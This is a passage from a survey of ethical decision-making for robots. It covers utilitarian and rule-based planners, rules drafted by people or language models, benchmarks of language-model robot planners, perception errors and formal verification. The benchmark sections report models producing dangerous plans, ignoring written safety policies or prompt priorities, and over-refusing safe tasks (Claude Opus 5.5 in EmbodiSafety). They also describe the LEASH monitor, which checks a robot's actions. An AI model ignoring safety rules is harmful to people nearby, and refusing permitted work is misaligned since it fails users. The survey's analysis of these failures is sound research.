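Stealing has an expected utility of 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. Hal survives the wait with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. If utilitarianism is the only theory, Hal should steal. Waiting then has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 0, even in the history where both people die, because stealing had the higher expected utility.

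Adding an absolute ban on theft with the same rank reverses the verdict. Every history of stealing breaks the ban and no history of waiting does, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1, while waiting still has 0.84.

Although the two theories have equal rank, utilitarianism can never override the ban on stealing. Stealing is certain to break the ban, so its total is at least 1. Waiting faces attacks only from utilitarianism, so its total can't exceed 1. Even if Hal had one chance in a million of surviving the wait, the planner would still make him wait. It would do the same if the ban were on borrowing Carla's phone to call an ambulance, because an attack counts the same whether the wrong is large or small.

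Kolker and colleagues also ran a larger version, with the delivery 200 minutes away and time divided into 20 steps. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Hal can walk to Carla's house (with a 0.2 chance of arrest), search it, leave money and take the insulin. They used one theory for Hal's welfare and another for Carla's.

| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability | Running time |
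|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 | 44.5 ms |
| Carla ranked first | Wait | 0 | 44.7 ms |
| Hal ranked first | Steal | 0 | 44.0 ms |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft equal | Steal | 0.237 | 59.2 ms |

This time the ban does not reverse the verdict, probably because Hal is unlikely to reach the insulin. To do so he must survive two steps and avoid arrest, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128, exactly the amount the ban adds to the total. In all other histories he dies or is arrested before he can steal anything, so there is no theft to regret. A planned theft that will probably fail therefore counts as a minor wrong.

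Kolker and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.109 comes from histories in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But the second critical question rules out regret in those histories, because stealing gave Hal his best chance of living. Carla's death explains the number better. After the theft she goes 18 steps without insulin, which she survives with probability 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15, and 0.128 × 0.85 is about 0.109. The chosen policy therefore gives Hal a 12.8% chance of living and Carla a 10.9% chance of dying. Kolker and colleagues say this choice matches intuition because Hal is in greater danger, but many people would disagree once they saw how likely the theft was to kill Carla.

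The planner can also handle ordinary goals. A robot that invested a company's money as ethically as possible might give it all to charity, so the designer sets a budget for how much the policy may cost before it reaches its goal. With such a goal added, the planner took between 43.6 and 58.0 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of a policy, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

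### Probabilities, theories and sums

All these planners need probabilities, and their verdicts can depend on the values used. If Hal's hourly chance of dying is p, the two-hour wait has an expected utility of −10 × (1 − (1 − p)²), which equals −5 when p is about 0.29. A utilitarian planner selects waiting if p is below that and stealing if it is above. Nobody in Hal's position would know p so precisely. The 2023 program by Kolker and colleagues also accepts verbal estimates, on a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. But on that scale "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points.

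Someone also has to approve a list of theories. Kolker and colleagues leave this to owners, regulators and the people affected, but the number of theories matters as well as which ones are chosen. In the two-hour case, suppose a stakeholder adds a theory that counts only Hal's welfare. It condemns waiting in the same histories as utilitarianism does, so waiting's total doubles to 1.68 while stealing's stays at 1, and Hal steals instead of waiting. Ranking the theories prevents this, but the right ranking can depend on the situation, as it did for the blood-delivery robot. Knoks and Slavkovik use an example in which saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might come first. Even with the right theories, how well a robot complies with them depends on the quality of its model. Svegliato and colleagues give the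 example of a car whose ethical rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife, and recommend that its manual tell the owner this.

Moral worth also has to add up over the steps of a policy. It need not be a number, since the planner for Hal's case can track whether he has broken a law, but a better continuation must always make the whole policy better. Fairness can break this rule because it depends on who has already waited. If the care robot is late with three tablets, the total delay is the same whether three residents wait once each or Ben waits every time. A designer can add a variable that records who has waited, but this makes the problem larger, and the designer has to foresee the need for it. A total also doesn't record what the robot gave up. Knoks and Slavkovik note that someone who misses dinner to save the child has done the right thing and still owes the friend an apology. A robot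 that had only the total couldn't tell that it owed one.

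## Where do a planner's ethical rules come from, and can language models supply them?

Every planner described so far works from rules, values or penalties that somebody has already written down. Writing them is a large job. The managers of a care home may want their robot to respect privacy, but a planner can't use that principle until someone turns it into conditions on particular actions. The robot might have to knock before it enters Anna's room, and not read out her prescriptions in the corridor. A hospital would need different conditions, because patients share wards and nurses have to know what each of them is taking. Even in one place, the right way to apply a principle can depend on the circumstances. *Principles2Plan* gives the example of a driverless car taking an unauthorised short cut. Beneficence, the principle of doing good, may justify this if the passenger urgently needs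 a doctor, but not on a leisure trip.

People can work out such conditions among themselves, or a language model can draft them. A language model can also do the planning itself, so that nobody has to write out every condition.

### Asking people

One way to collect rules from people is as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for this and applies it to a care robot. The robot helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and it can call for help in an emergency.

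The developers first list what the robot can sense and do. A camera that can spot a fall, for example, can also intrude on privacy. Ethicists, lawyers, regulators, developers and users then look for a proxy for each principle, something the robot can detect or do that stands in for the principle. For autonomy, the proxy is whether the person assents to a call for help, which the robot detects through speech recognition.

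Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless …", often with a time limit. Three of the robot's rules are:

- **R1:** When it is mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless they are busy, in which case remind them later.
- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

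These are defeasible rules in a form that a nurse could read and that software can translate into logic and check for faults. Two rules conflict if the robot can't always obey both. For example, if the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, R2 requires a call by the third minute but R3 forbids one until the fourth. A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always means obeying it too. A rule to call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant here.

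A second tool checks all the rules together and finds sets that are too weak to prevent a known harm, or so strict that they stop the robot from doing its job. R3 is too strict because an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would not call for help when they most needed it. Calinescu and colleagues apply the ban only if the person is responsive, which means the robot must also be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer.

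To resolve the conflict with R2, they cut the ban from 4 minutes to 1. The robot then has time to report a fire, but when someone falls and there is no fire, R3 no longer stops it from calling an ambulance after one minute, even if the person has clearly refused one. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would have avoided this. Software can find a conflict, but people have to decide how to resolve it. If they can't agree, or if the robot would need abilities that nobody can build, Calinescu and colleagues think cancelling the project is a good outcome.

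Some rules contain words without sharp boundaries. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026), a robot must open the curtains when asked unless the user is undressed, but must open them even then if the user is "highly distressed". The paper uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The user gives each type of clothing a score, such as 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers and 1 for a dress, and sets a threshold for being dressed, such as 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers score 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. A sock and a hat score 0.23, which is too low, and adding a second sock doesn't raise the score.

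The robot measures distress by combining the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into one score. In the worked example, the score is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed. At 0.59 it would have left them closed, so the rule still has a sharp boundary, now a numerical one. It makes sense for users to decide what counts as dressed, since this depends on taste and culture. But the researchers chose the distress threshold themselves, and a fever could raise the score of someone who is calm. They worked through this one case and did not test the method on a robot.

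### Letting a language model draft the rules

Collecting rules in this way takes a lot of people and a lot of time. *Principles2Plan*, a prototype from the University of New South Wales, gets a language model to write the first draft. The user goes through four steps:

1. **Input.** The user uploads the planning problem in PDDL, a standard language for describing actions, states and goals. They add any assumptions and the principles that matter, such as beneficence or privacy, and choose a language model.
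2. **Rules.** The model proposes rules in plain English and explains each one. Every rule has ethical features, which can be negative, like dishonesty, or positive. The user edits, deletes or adds rules and ranks the importance of each feature from 1 to 5.
3. **Code.** The model translates the rules into an extended version of PDDL, and the user checks the code against the English.
4. **Plan.** A program converts the code into action costs, and an ordinary classical planner finds a plan. The screen shows this plan next to the one the planner finds without the ethical rules.

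For the care robot, the model might propose a rule against taking another resident's medicine. If the user ranked the rule 5, they could then see the six-step plan that obeys it next to the four-step plan that steals the medicine. But the program turns each rule's rank into a cost for the planner, and depending on how it does this, a longer corridor could make the theft optimal again.

The researchers evaluated only the method behind the interface, using a fairly small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The rules it generated scored 0.82 on a measure of how similar sentences are in meaning, and it produced code successfully 82.2% of the time. Neither figure measures whether the rules were right. Sentences that contradict each other can still score as similar, such as "The robot may tell her family" and "The robot may not tell her family". The paper reports no study with users and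 no test of whether the plans were more ethical. Users also have to read PDDL, and the researchers acknowledge that the intended users are unlikely to know it.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, provide better evidence of how much checking such drafts need. They had a language model write 33,728 planning problems based on household tasks, hospital injury records and a database of social norms, each with formal conditions for when an action is dangerous. Automatic checks eliminated 46% of the problems. Human reviewers then rejected about a third of the rest, including 55% of those based on social norms. Some of the rejected problems had implausible settings rather than bad rules, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, accepting every draft without reading it would be a serious risk, particularly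 with rules about privacy or manners.

### Letting a language model make the plan

A language model can also replace the planner. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a model for this purpose. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls it a "high-level brain for robots". The model watches video, talks to people and breaks tasks into steps, then passes each step to another model, which moves the robot.

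Language models have only recently become able to plan well, and whether they can reach a goal is no longer the main concern. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested them on 360 new problems, some of which needed hundreds of steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. Language models don't guarantee that their plans work, so a separate program had to check each one. They also use far more computing power than classical planners.

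Designers can give language models ethical rules in ordinary language. In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put the rules in the model's prompt and call them a constitution. To generate the rules, they give a model a photo of an ordinary home or office, and it suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator edits the photo to show the change. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) generates constitutions from science fiction instead.

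The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model's judgments about which instructions are undesirable match people's. Agreement was highest, at 84.3%, with a generated constitution, and lower with constitutions written by people or with none. Automatically amending the rules to make them more nuanced raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. A long, detailed constitution held up better when the model was compromised than a short one, which depends more on the model behaving well by default.

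ASIMOV tests judgements about instructions, whereas SafeAgentBench gives agents hazardous tasks in a simulated home and records whether they refuse. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) found that the most cautious of the nine agents originally tested refused only 10% of these tasks. *MADRA* (2025) reported that a system in which several AI agents debate the risk of a task refused 92% of hazardous tasks and completed 73% of safe ones. A single model prompted to think about safety refused 85% of hazardous tasks, but it also refused too many safe ones.

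### Safe requests, dangerous plans

A plan can be dangerous even when the request is harmless, so refusing bad requests isn't enough. Suppose someone tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The robot could achieve the goal by putting the knife on the table, but the child could reach it there. Putting it in a drawer takes a few more steps and is safe.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake with DESPITE, a benchmark made up of the 12,279 problems that passed their review. The model is given all the relevant facts, including that a child is near the table, but not the conditions that make an action dangerous. A plan counts as safe if it reaches the goal without meeting any of those conditions. On a set of 1,044 harder problems, Gemini 3 Pro failed to find a working plan only 0.4% of the time, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. Nearly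 a fifth of the working plans from GPT-5, the best model, were also dangerous.

Larger models were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. Among 18 open models, the share of problems with a working plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. The models had particular trouble noticing breaches of privacy and social norms. In one case, a delivery robot interrupted a church service instead of waiting.

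The difficulty also grows with the number of hazards. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether single actions were safe, and the best model was right 92.6% of the time. They then gave the models household tasks averaging about 22 steps and 12 hazards, such as a metal spoon left in a microwave. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78% of these tasks safely, and no other model reached 65%. The models had a complete written description of each room, so errors in visual perception can't explain the result.

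Two benchmarks from November 2026 cover newer models. In *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model sees images of a robot at work and chooses one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask a question, take precautions, recover from a mistake or hand over to a person. It must also identify the risk and give a suitable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% of decisions fully correct for single images and 61.5% for sequences. It never simply went ahead with a harmful request, but when the right answer for a single image was to proceed, it chose something else 49.2% of the time.

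Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, let models control robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones. They counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or risked it, for example by carrying milk over a power strip. They also tested a safeguard, LEASH, in which the planning model reads a written safety policy and a second, faster model uses the same policy to check the request, every proposed action, and operations that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper. The table shows the percentage of harmful runs.

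| Model | Simulation | Simulation with LEASH | Real robot | Real robot with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23 | 0.00 | 15.38 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48 | 1.45 | 38.46 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23 | 12.68 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 23.08 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06 | 5.80 | 15.38 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 76.92 | 38.46 |

LEASH made a large difference and added less than 2% to the time GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took in simulation. The results showing zero harmful runs on the real robot are limited evidence of safety, because each is based on only 13 runs. A model that caused harm in one run out of ten would still have about a one in four chance of causing none in 13. The four models with no harmful runs each completed 11 of the 13 tasks. They caused no harm in the other two, moving a cleaver around someone's hand and handing someone a small knife,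 because they failed to do them.

Google DeepMind has also extended its own tests. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds tests of whether a model keeps to physical operating constraints. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when unsure. The announcement gave no scores.

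### Rules for a planner, or a model that plans

The main argument for letting a language model plan is that it can respond to situations nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose a resident's grandchild is visiting, and the care robot has to put down a pair of scissors. If the planning problem has no variable for children, no rule can mention them, and a classical planner will have the robot put the scissors in the nearest place. A language model might have the robot put them out of the child's reach. Calinescu and colleagues accept that no set of rules can cover every situation, and quote Alan Turing to that effect.

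But models don't always notice danger, and DESPITE shows how often they miss it even when given the relevant facts. A conventional planning program found a safe plan for every problem in that benchmark once it was told which conditions were dangerous. The models' main weakness is recognising danger. People can help with this beforehand by correcting rules that a model drafts, and a planner can then apply the corrected rules every time.

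Written rules are also easier to inspect. A nurse can read R3 and object to it, software can find its conflict with R2 before the robot is switched on, and a model checker can test whether a design obeys it. In one design that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the robot kept fetching ingredients after the user fell, and the check showed that it would call for help too late. Sermanet and colleagues favour constitutions partly because people can read and change them. But people can't tell what a robot will do from reading its constitution. In the tests by Han and colleagues, models often ignored the priorities in their prompts, and Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon sometimes appeared to ignore the safety policy.

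A language model's behaviour can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to 50 of their problems, GPT-5-mini still found working plans nearly every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points. Irrelevant actions may slow a classical planner, but they can't make it return a plan that breaks a hard constraint. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested four model setups directing a humanoid robot over 40 sessions and found that the minimum level of safety also depended on the model family. A care home that updated its robot's model would therefore have to test the robot again, even if it kept the same constitution.

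When a robot hands out medicines, it is better for a language model to draft the rules and a planner to apply them, because the task is repetitive, the relevant facts are mostly known in advance, and a mistake could kill someone. The case is weaker for a robot that tidies homes, where the hazards are too varied to list. For that robot, a language model with a written policy and separate checks, as in LEASH, may be the only practical choice, although the checks are also a model's judgements and so cannot prove that an action is acceptable.

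Language models and classical planners can also work together, a combination that Corrêa and colleagues consider promising. In the care home, a planner could handle the medicines while a language model watched for anything the rules didn't cover, such as the visiting grandchild, and called a nurse. If the model were as cautious as Claude Opus 5.5 was in EmbodiSafety, many of those calls would be unnecessary. Staff who got tired of them might start to ignore the robot even when a call was necessary.

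## Do ethical constraints still hold once the robot perceives and moves?

A robot can do wrong even when its planner applies the right rules correctly, for example if it mistakes Ben's tablet for Anna's. The planner reasons with symbols such as pos(b) = corridor, and the robot has to set their values using its cameras and other sensors, a task known as grounding. The planner also has to predict what each action will do, and the motors have to carry it out. A robot that correctly decides to go round a resident can still hit her with its arm.

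### A robot arm with a legal code

Waldner and colleagues measured how much a planner's compliance drops when its facts come from a camera. In their simulation, a robot arm uses a paddle to push a 9 cm cube across a 3×3 grid of cells, each about 13 cm wide. The cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and has to reach the opposite one. The direct route crosses the centre cell, which is off-limits.

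The other rules work like a checkpoint. Near the start of a run, a sign turns yellow, and the arm must first push the cube into a yellow cell. If the cube gets there without having crossed the centre, the sign turns green and the arm may use the centre cell. If the cube has already crossed the centre, the sign turns red and the arm must stop moving. If the cube is in the centre illegally, a contrary-to-duty obligation requires the arm to push it to the nearest legal cell.

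Before each push, the system goes through these steps:

1. A learned world model, a neural network trained to predict how a scene will change, takes in a camera image and the position of the arm and predicts the result of a possible push.
2. Smaller networks called probes read the cube's position and the colour of the sign from the world model's internal representation.
3. A program that reasons in defeasible deontic logic treats these readings as facts and works out what the rules require.
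4. A motion planner grows a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long, and cuts off any push that would put the cube somewhere illegal.
5. The arm makes the first push of the chosen plan, and the process starts again.

The researchers compared this law-abiding agent with an unconstrained one, which ignored the rules, and a penalised one, which could break them if doing so brought the cube at least half a cell closer to its goal. Each agent had 400 runs, covering 50 variations of each of eight tasks. A run counted as compliant if no part of the cube ever entered an illegal cell.

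The law-abiding agent complied in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the unconstrained one. When the researchers gave the law-abiding agent the cube's true position from the simulator, its compliance rose to 93%. So about four-fifths of its failures came from wrong information about the cube's position, and the rest from the rules, the search or the difficulty of the task.

Obeying the law also made the arm less likely to get the cube to its goal. The law-abiding agent succeeded in 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the unconstrained agent and 95.8% for the penalised one. Once an error had carried the cube through the centre, the sign turned red and the law-abiding agent stopped, while agents that ignored the sign carried on.

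The arm responded to changes in the law. When the sign forbade the centre, the law-abiding agent pushed the cube into it on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign allowed it. In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule midway through each run that required the cube to return to its starting cell and cancelled any permission to use the centre. The cube was in the centre when the rule was added in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there legally until then. The arm moved it out by the next step in 114 of the 152. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the motion planner took 12.5 seconds per push.

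### When the facts are wrong

The predicted position of the cube was off by 3.1 cm on average, which matters because a cube in the exact middle of a cell next to the centre has only about 2 cm to spare. One prediction in ten was off by at least 6.7 cm (half a cell), and one in a hundred by at least 19 cm (more than a whole cell). Waldner and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between the world and the reasoner's facts the "grounding gap". Their figures combine errors in reading the scene with errors in predicting the push, so they don't show which an engineer should fix first.

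A false belief can make a robot infer a duty it doesn't have, as well as miss one it does. The law-abiding agent concluded 129 times that it had to push the cube out of the centre, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there. The care robot could make the same mistake. If it wrongly believed that it had given Anna Ben's tablet, it would fetch a replacement and leave Ben with two. A compliance rate wouldn't reveal this error, since the robot would be following its rules.

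One remedy is to leave a margin. When Waldner and colleagues made the planner treat the cube as larger than it was, with a 4 cm margin, compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7% and the arm also reached its goal more often. But a margin wide enough to cover an error of 19 cm would block most of the grid, and they leave the best size to future work. Margins also handle errors in position better than errors in labels. For a tablet, the nearest equivalent would be a rule that the robot calls a nurse unless it is almost certain whose tablet it is holding.

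A robot can also perceive the relevant facts without recognizing that they matter. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 simulated scenes. In each, the robot could reach its goal by following a social norm or by breaking it, for example by using a crosswalk or cutting across the road. The instructions never mentioned the norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, acting as planners, reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They kept out of private rooms 0.7% of the time, which rose to 71.3% when the prompt stated the rule.

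The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help.

| Added to the prompt | Norm followed (%) | Goal reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6 | 77.6 |
| Five general norms from a database | 24.5 | 83.6 |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| The rule itself | 70.4 | 74.9 |

Describing the scene helped almost as much as stating the rule, while general norms hardly helped. This suggests that the model already encoded the norms but had trouble identifying when one applied. The comparison somewhat favours scene descriptions, because a person chose which facts to include, which strongly hinted at what mattered, and nobody checked whether the norms from the database were relevant. Newer models may also do better. Still, a care home may gain less from giving its robot a longer list of principles than from improving its ability to detect relevant details,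 such as a closed door.

### One rule, several readings

Even with perfect facts, someone has to turn a verdict into a limit on movement. The rule "The cube must not enter the centre cell" has four possible readings, because "the cube" could mean its midpoint or the whole of it, and "enter" could cover its entire path or only the places where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four. The table shows the percentage of runs that complied with this one rule under each reading.

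| Agent | Whole cube, entire path | Whole cube, at rest | Midpoint, entire path | Midpoint, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 11.3 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 35.2 |
| Penalised | 44.8 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| Law-abiding | 65.5 | 83.3 | 94.8 | 97.8 |

The choice of reading changed the law-abiding agent's score by up to 32.3 percentage points, more than perfect perception did. It also changed how useful the law appeared to be. The law-abiding agent complied 5.8 times as often as the unconstrained one on the strictest reading, but only 2.8 times as often on the most lenient. The researchers did not repeat the runs for each reading, so an agent that planned under a different reading might have behaved differently.

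The researchers noticed the four readings only when they built the environment and tried to enforce the rule in it. Someone drafting the rule on paper would probably have missed them. A care home that tells its robot not to enter Ben's room would face the same ambiguity. The robot might stay in the corridor and reach through the doorway with its arm, or cut across a corner of the room on its way somewhere else. Waldner and colleagues recommend that every rule come with the measurement its drafters had in mind, so that others can check the engineer's choice.

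### Simulating the consequences

Roboticists met some of these problems when they first put ethical rules on physical robots. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built what Winfield later called an "ethical zombie", using an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. Its "consequence engine" simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

In one example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The engine scores a safe outcome 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

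| Robot's action | Outcome for robot | Outcome for person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. If she is equally safe whatever it does, it chooses an action that is safe for itself. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, which keeps her out of the hole, whereas a filter that only blocked collisions would have let her fall.

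In the experiments, a second e-puck stood in for the person. It couldn't detect the hole, but it avoided obstacles, so the ethical robot could turn it aside by getting in its way. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, each 10 seconds into the future. The ethical robot saved the second e-puck in every run.

The researchers then added a third e-puck to represent a second person in danger. In 33 runs, the robot saved one person 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, explains that the robot had time to save one person but sometimes "dithers". It would set off towards one, detect that the other was also in danger, turn round and reach neither.

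The robot failed mainly because it chose again every half second and nothing held it to its earlier choices. Its rule and its facts had little to do with the failure, and each choice was reasonable when the robot made it, since both people were in equal danger. Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between two people, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. Even without that rule, the robot would have done better by tossing a coin and sticking to the result.

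The robot had to perceive very little in the experiments. Overhead cameras tracked every robot, the researchers programmed the hole into the simulator beforehand, and a laptop ran the engine. As a result, the robot couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings, such as a new hole.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to NAO robots, which are small humanoids, and used Asimov's three laws as the test code. The laws put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. The robot guessed where the "person", another NAO, was going from the direction it was facing, and assumed that it would walk there in a straight line. It then simulated going to either of two places in the arena or to one of three points where it might block the person's path. It scored the person's safety as:

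1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the person's final distance from the danger in metres. The score is about 0.08 at the danger and 0.92 half a metre away. Orders and the robot's own safety counted only if the score was above 0.75, meaning the person ended up more than about 36 cm from the danger. Vanderelst and Winfield say that they chose the numbers in the formula arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results.

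The robot behaved as the laws required in all four experiments. It stayed away from the dangerous place when left alone, went there when ordered to, approached it to block a person who was walking into danger, and delayed obeying an order until it had blocked the person. To prevent needless switching, it acted on its best option only if that option scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. The experiments included only one person to protect, so they couldn't show whether this threshold would stop the dithering.

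### Proving what a physical robot will choose

A few successful runs can't show what a robot will do in situations nobody tried. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could examine. The checker tried every combination of predicted outcomes for four possible actions. It proved that the engine would select an action it predicted would put a person in the hole only if it predicted that every other action would too.

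They also tried to prove that nobody would ever fall in, using a model that placed the robot, two people and the hole on a 5×5 grid. The proof failed because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. On the grid, one person never fell in and the other fell in 71.9% of the time, which is very different from what happened with the e-pucks. The grid robot could reach any square in one step, and the people on the grid moved at random intervals instead of steadily. The 71.9% figure is reliable only to the extent that the grid is realistic, but the result about the engine's choices doesn't depend on the grid.

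In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, combined the humanoid robots with a verified decision-maker. Their ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks and the part that turns tasks into movements. It works in four stages:

1. A simulator predicts where each proposed task would leave the robot and the person.
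2. If every task would leave the person too close to danger, a simple planner suggests three points where the robot could step in.
3. A BDI program compares all the options by Asimov's laws, in order of priority.
4. A recorder, which they call an ethical black box, stores the robot's beliefs, the comparisons and the choice.

The program ranks the options because the earlier robots' method, which added everything into one score, was harder to understand and verify. As with the unmanned aircraft, a model checker could then go through every set of beliefs the program might have.

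Bremner and colleagues demonstrated the robot in five situations, reporting one typical run for each, and it followed the laws every time. In the first rescues, however, it misjudged how long the walk would take and reached the person from the side instead of standing in the way. The rescues still worked because the robot reconsidered its options about once a second. The researchers had also left a margin for such errors. Being within 1 metre of the dangerous object counted as danger, but the robot tried to keep everyone 1.5 metres away. When they added a preference for arriving early, the robot blocked the person's path, though much closer to the danger.

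With two options, the checker took under a minute for each of Asimov's laws and covered 1,192 states. With three options, the researchers stopped it after a week. They then added assumptions that any sensible world would satisfy, such as that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. The checker then took 64 to 76 hours per law and covered 1.7 million states. However, the rescue demonstrations involved five options: the two objects in the arena and the three points on the person's path. The result probably extends to five options, because the program compares them in pairs, but the checker did not establish this.

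### What a proof about the cognitive level covers

This proof, like the one for the unmanned aircraft, covers only what the robot chooses given its beliefs. Bremner and colleagues write that in an unpredictable world, nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

The proof takes the rest of the robot on trust:

- **Perception:** The robot's beliefs about where things are have to be true. Four overhead cameras saw to that in the laboratory, and the researchers told the robot which object was dangerous.
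- **Prediction:** The simulator has to be right about what will happen. It assumed that people walk in straight lines and don't know what is dangerous, which is not how most residents of a care home behave.
- **Control:** The robot has to carry out what it chose. A NAO can fall over as it walks, so the researchers wrote a rule preferring shorter walks when the person is close to danger.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the general relationship as an implication:

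(the model has the property) ∧ (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

If an assumption fails, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the robot. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of machines that act in the physical world, and found that those about sensing and perception were often vague. An assumption such as "the detector is reliable" is hard to test, but "the detector misreads fewer than one label in 10,000 under ward lighting" is worth checking because it could turn out to be false.

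Engineers have some ways of dealing with assumptions once they have stated them. Bremner and colleagues describe software that watches for violations while the robot is running, so that the robot can react when it leaves the conditions the proof covers. To help explain accidents afterwards, Waldner and colleagues' system logs the rule, the facts and the verdict for every decision. By comparing the log with what happened, they could tell whether the robot had misread the situation or reasoned wrongly. That was easy in a simulator, where the cube's true position is always available, but in a care home someone would have to find out by other means whose tablet the robot had picked up.

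A proof can also account for perception errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a method that measures how often a neural network makes each kind of mistake under particular conditions and builds these rates into the model. The verifier can then put an upper limit on the probability that the whole system fails, even as conditions change. Case studies cover a system that guides aircraft along taxiways and a simulated racing car. For the care robot, such a guarantee would be weaker in form than "the robot never chooses to take a tablet it believes is Ben's", but more informative for Ben, because it would limit how often the robot actually takes his tablet, provided that the labels and lighting in the home resemble those in the test data.

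## What does virtue ethics require of deliberation, and which parts does a planner perform?

A designer can delete the action of taking Ben's tablet, so that the care robot never does it. A human carer might leave the tablet alone only because there is a camera in the corridor. Both behave as an honest carer would, but virtue ethicists would not call either one honest. In their view, honesty also depends on what an agent notices, wants and feels, and on why it acts.

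### Virtue, choice and cleverness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as a deeply rooted disposition to notice, value, feel, desire, choose and act in certain ways. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason not to say something, prefers honest friends, and is distressed when people close to her cheat. A series of honest acts is therefore poor evidence of honesty if nobody knows the reasons behind them.

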